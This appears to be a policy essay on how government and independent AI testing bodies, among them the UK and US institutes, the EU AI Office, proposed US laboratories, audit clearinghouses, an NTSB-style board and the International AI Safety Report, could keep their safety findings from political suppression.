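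Burnham's office published the letter the next day. That afternoon, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he told a parliamentary committee that countries had to agree on human control of AI. Quick release is welcome, but it is weak evidence of independence when the findings support the prime minister's argument.

The two reports from the summer are better evidence, though they mainly embarrassed American companies and the institute itself. A harder case would be a finding that an AI system used by a British ministry was unsafe, or that a danger Burnham had emphasised was smaller than he claimed. Narayan has also said the institute will help shape international technical standards, and staff may find it harder to publish a result that undermines a standard their government is promoting abroad. The US institute has a similar problem because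 it has been instructed to oppose foreign regulation.

### South Korea, the European Union, Japan and Canada

Other governments have tried stronger legal foundations or used established organisations as hosts.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Power to demand access | Political change since it opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A ministry | No statute of its own | None | New ruling party in 2024, new prime minister in 2026 |
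| South Korea's institute | A state-funded research institute | Named in a 2024 law | None of its own, but its ministry can investigate | New president from the rival party in 2025 |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Enforces the EU's AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | European elections in 2024, same Commission president |
| Japan's institute | A government technology agency | No statute of its own | None | Two new prime ministers, same leading party |
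| Canada's institute | A ministry, with two research bodies | No statute of its own | None | New prime minister in 2025, same party |

South Korea is the best comparison for a change of government. Its institute opened in November 2024 within the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. A month later, just after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which lists the institute's tasks, including studying risks and developing evaluation methods. The Act took effect in January 2026 under Lee Jae-myung, who came from the rival party.

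Under South Korea's law, the science minister "may" operate the institute but does not have to, so a hostile minister could cut back its work without breaking the law. South Korea stayed in the international network of institutes after the change of president, and the network met in Seoul in July 2026. The law may have helped the institute survive, but the institute already had a host before the law passed, both parties supported the law, and it has not been tested under a government that wanted to close the institute.

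A developer that sells its model in Europe can't simply end its relationship with the EU AI Office after a bad result, as it can with the institutes in Britain or the United States. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, if those aren't enough, evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

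But the power mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU. It would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had made available only to American organisations. The office is also part of the Commission and has no separate board to protect it from the commissioners. The Act doesn't require it to publish every evaluation, so legal access to a model doesn't guarantee that the results will be honest or public. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission before and after the 2024 elections, so the office has not yet worked under a new president.

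Japan and Canada relied less on new law. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency. Canada opened one that November under its industry ministry, and the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR do much of its work. A host organisation provides laboratories, experienced managers and a budget that doesn't depend entirely on one minister's interest in AI, but it can also quietly move staff to other projects. Both institutes have outlasted the leaders who founded them, but this is only modest evidence of resilience because each country's leading party stayed in power.

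### The international network

The US institute launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members as of February 2026: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

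The network's new name describes its work reasonably well. Members met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss practices for automated evaluations, and in February they published areas of agreement and open questions. The US institute was still interested in the network, but its government's reasons for belonging had changed. NIST presented American participation in more political terms, as a way to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

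Joint work on methods can survive changes in personnel. In April 2026, Liz Kendall promised that Britain would publish best practice for evaluating models at the institutes' July meeting, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Burnham removed her on July 20, and three days later the institute posted an account of best practice and open questions from the meeting in Seoul. Several institutes had prepared the work, so it didn't depend on one minister.

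Results for a particular model are harder to protect this way, and the network has produced few of them. In a 2025 exercise on testing agents, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. The fraud and leak tests used two models in nine languages. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests across languages and institutes, and treated the models' scores as secondary.

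How well a joint test protects a result depends on who may publish it. Suppose two governments each have a 30% chance of wanting to suppress an awkward report, and they decide independently. If either can publish alone, the chance of suppression is 9%, because both must refuse. If both must agree to publish, the chance rises to 51%, because either can block the report. A joint test can therefore make a finding less secure than a test by one institute, unless the partners agree in advance that each may publish. Each would also need its own copy of the data and the developer's permission.

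Britain's agreement with the United States kept the two countries' institutes working together, but it couldn't stop one government from cutting off the other's access to models. In April 2024 the institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. Both governments have since changed hands, yet the institutes still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Two months later, the White House asked American companies to keep their new models from British testers.

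In April, Kendall proposed that Britain work more closely with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Britain signed an agreement with Australia's institute in May and issued a joint statement with Germany in June. These partners could keep copies of a report and publish it if the British or American government lost interest, and they could repeat tests on open-weight models. They are much less able to test unreleased American models, because the companies that hold them answer first to the US government.

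## Proposals for testing bodies further from political control

Foreign partners can protect only some findings, so several proposals would assign testing to a U.S. body that political leaders would find harder to control.

| Design | Who pays | Who chooses the leaders | Access to models | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal research centres | Defense Department | The university or non-profit that runs the centre | Voluntary, under the June 2026 order | Federal agencies |
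| National AI laboratory | Commerce Department | An operator that Commerce selects | Voluntary | Researchers may publish, but have no duty to |
| Clearinghouse for private auditors | Developers, through voluntary fees | Auditors choose their own, and the government oversees them | Developers that opt in | In a related design, every test leads to a public statement |
| Independent agency | Congress | The president, with the Senate's consent, for fixed terms | Legal power to demand evidence | The agency's own board |

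### Research centres and a national laboratory

A federally funded research and development centre is an organisation that a university or non-profit runs for a government agency under a long-term agreement. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, is one example.

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed that the Defense Department name some research centres as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409, which created a classified hacking test. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the centres already have secure buildings and technical staff.

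The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. But the same restriction leaves a centre with few other customers if it displeases its sponsor. The NSA, which has the final say on the test's threshold, is part of the Defense Department, so the assessors would be checking part of the department that pays them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new centre. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times the US institute's $10 million. The proposal compares the full version to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and $130 million a year.

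Much of the case for a laboratory is about pay. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. A laboratory could pay above the cap and let researchers publish freely, which many companies don't. However, the proposal presents publication as a recruiting tool and does not require the laboratory to release the results of model tests.

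The laboratory would have some protection from a change of president. Recent centres took 12 to 18 months to set up, and a sponsoring agreement can last up to five years. If Commerce announced the laboratory in January 2027 and took 18 months to set it up, a five-year agreement would run until July 2033, after the next presidential term ends.

A hostile Secretary could still deny the laboratory work, because Commerce and NIST would set its priorities through their contracts. Sponsors can also interfere in the details. The Energy Department tightened oversight of its own laboratories after concerns about how it managed them, which led to complaints of micromanagement. The new laboratory would also support export promotion and trade negotiations, so its managers, like the US institute's, would have a reason to soften a bad result about an American model.

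### A clearinghouse for private evaluators

Private evaluators are less exposed to presidential control but often have closer ties to AI companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and some of the outside evaluators receive money from developers they help to evaluate. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), NPR reports doubts about the field's independence as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with it.

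The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms and assign one to each audit, so that companies would not choose their own testers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to the clearinghouse. An auditor who found a serious problem would have less reason to fear losing the client. The proposal cites financial auditing as a model but goes further, since American public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

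The clearinghouse would still depend on developers as a group. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, counts roughly five companies in the bill's top tier. If five companies paid equal fees, one leaving after a bad audit would cut the clearinghouse's income by a fifth. The bill would make leaving harder by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year. Top-tier companies would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for compulsory audits because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

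The clearinghouse would also be exposed to politics because it would be a federal body. Its designers would leave the testing to private firms because they argue that recent Supreme Court decisions will erode the independence of federal agencies, but an administration could still accredit friendly auditors or drop a critical one. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would avoid this with a pooled fund that has an independent manager and its own eligibility rules for assessors. The fund would have no legal authority over a developer that refused to take part.

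Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that Trump administration officials were weighing a similar idea, an independent regulator with industry input. Finra is the private, industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) also prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls.

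*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes the most detailed publication rule. It applies to independent verification organisations, the licensed private testers that the advocacy group Fathom promotes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement with required sections on what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

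Because every evaluation would produce such a statement, a company couldn't suppress only the bad ones. Some current arrangements are weaker. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer keep adverse findings private. The public then learns only that a review took place.

### Whether companies act on published findings

An independent tester that publishes everything may still change very little. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies act on outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and narrowed these down:

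- 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, judged by developers' own safety frameworks.
- 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.
- 25 of those 179 (14%) had a specific and proportionate public response from the company. The other 154 did not.

The study counted a response only if the company documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would therefore count as not having responded. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%, not 14%. Companies also see some results before release, and a weakness they fix at that stage may never appear in a published report. The study therefore probably understates how much testing influences companies, though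 outsiders can't tell by how much.

The study also can't isolate the effect of publication, because that would require comparing these findings with similar ones that testers gave to companies privately, and outsiders can't see most of those. Still, the low count weakens the case that publicity alone forces repairs. Governments did little more with the findings. The study found that 40 of the 211 had influenced policy, and only one case involved binding action.

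Casper and his colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, company responses, repairs and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. A developer would then at least have to say whether it had fixed a problem and, if not, why.

### An independent agency like the NTSB

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has some of these procedures. According to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*, Congress has charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other forms of transport. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes but doesn't regulate airlines or manufacturers. It can issue subpoenas, and the Transportation Secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to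 the department.

The NTSB also publishes far more than any AI institute. After 67 people died in a collision near Washington in January 2025, it released over 19,000 pages of evidence, 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to Ryan's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations*. When a bill in Congress left out many of the recommendations, the NTSB (2026) released a letter from four board members saying so. One omitted recommendation concerned equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft.

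The board had been recommending that equipment for about two decades, and the aviation regulator still hadn't required it, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*. The board's recommendations aren't binding, so it relies on persistence and on Congress, where a separate bill would compel the regulator to act. That process is too slow for AI because developers replace their models so quickly.

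NTSB members serve five-year terms, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. By law, the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, but this protection is weak in practice. Trump dismissed the board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The Supreme Court has since ruled against such limits more broadly in *Slaughter*, a case about a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

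In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) argues for an AI commission, preferably with five members, even though he thinks Congress probably could not constitutionally make it independent. The president could instead publicly promise to remove members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but breaking it would be conspicuous. A later president would not have made the promise, however, and the commission would need protection most after a change of administration.

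An independent agency would not depend on developers' money or a sponsoring department, but it would still need the president to respect its members' terms and Congress to fund it every year. Its tests would also be easier to hide than accidents are. After a plane crash, the public knows that the National Transportation Safety Board owes it a report, because officials can't hide the crash, but they can hide the fact that anyone tested a model.

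A board that investigated AI incidents would resemble the NTSB more than one that tested models before release. Lawmakers from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The Biden administration had set up an earlier board for cyber incidents under an executive order. That board ended in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

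### The International AI Safety Report

An international report can also protect findings by keeping them in circulation when one government stops supporting the work. The governments at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned one on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, chaired by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts.

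Governments advise on the report's text but don't control it. More than 30 countries and international organisations now nominate members of an advisory panel. Under the rules for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final decision on scope, writers and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. For the 2026 edition, the chair and the writing team again had full discretion over the content.

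Vetoes would do even more damage in a body with many member governments than in a joint test by two institutes. If each of 30 governments could block a sentence, and each had an independent 5% chance of wanting to, at least one would block it 79% of the time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has governments approve its summaries line by line, accepting that difficulty in return for political support.

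The arrangement was tested in 2026, when the United States declined to sign the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* and it was published anyway. A Commerce Department lawyer was still on the panel in July 2025, according to the report's membership list, but the countries listed in the 2026 edition do not include the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts before declining to sign the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content or were avoiding international commitments in general. The published report still had writers from American universities and reviewers from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

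The report does not need any one government's approval, but it relies heavily on British support. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the report finds a long-term international home (UK government, 2025). *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the experts and advisers behind the second edition, whose secretariat staff came from UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British Crown owns the copyright, and a future British government could stop paying for new editions. It couldn't withdraw the old ones from circulation, because the licence lets anyone copy and republish the text.

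The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, with 40 members from all its regions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The panel's preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, also covers human rights and the environment, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The 2026 edition of Bengio's report had dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright to focus on newer risks. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the two bodies are not fully independent of each other.

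Neither report can include findings that nobody has published. Bengio's report synthesises existing research, so it can preserve what the US institute found about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but not the institute's unpublished test results. If governments publish selectively, the report may have the same gaps.

### What distance costs

Critics of these designs can object that a tester outside the government loses access to secrets and influence over decisions. It may not know which software flaws the NSA has found or how foreign hackers work, and so may misjudge how dangerous a model is. Its report may also arrive after officials have made their decision, whereas a government institute can brief a minister the same day.

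Much of the work doesn't require state secrets. The Federation of American Scientists says that only some staff at its proposed laboratory would need clearances. Testers more often need companies' confidential information, which private evaluators can sometimes get. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. However, METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

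That access depends on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's similar approach will create meaningful oversight.

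The research centres offer a partial solution for tests that do need classified information, because they already work in secure facilities without being part of an agency. But their staff still depend on the government for clearances. In April 2025 Trump ordered the suspension of clearances held by staff at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company, because it employed a former official he had fallen out with. A laboratory whose staff could lose their clearances in the same way would have reason to be careful about what it published.

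The objection about influence is harder to answer. Being inside the Commerce Department did not secure the US institute a role in Executive Order 14409, so being part of government does not guarantee influence. But the aviation regulator's long delay suggests that public pressure can be too slow to rely on, especially when a government review lasts no more than 30 days.

A testing body can inform officials without letting them control what its reports say. The National Transportation Safety Board must send Congress a copy of its budget requests and comments on legislation when it sends them to the White House, and no other official may demand to review them before Congress receives them. Under a similar rule, an AI testing body could give cleared agencies its full results on the day it finished a test and publish a summary on a date it had set before the test began.
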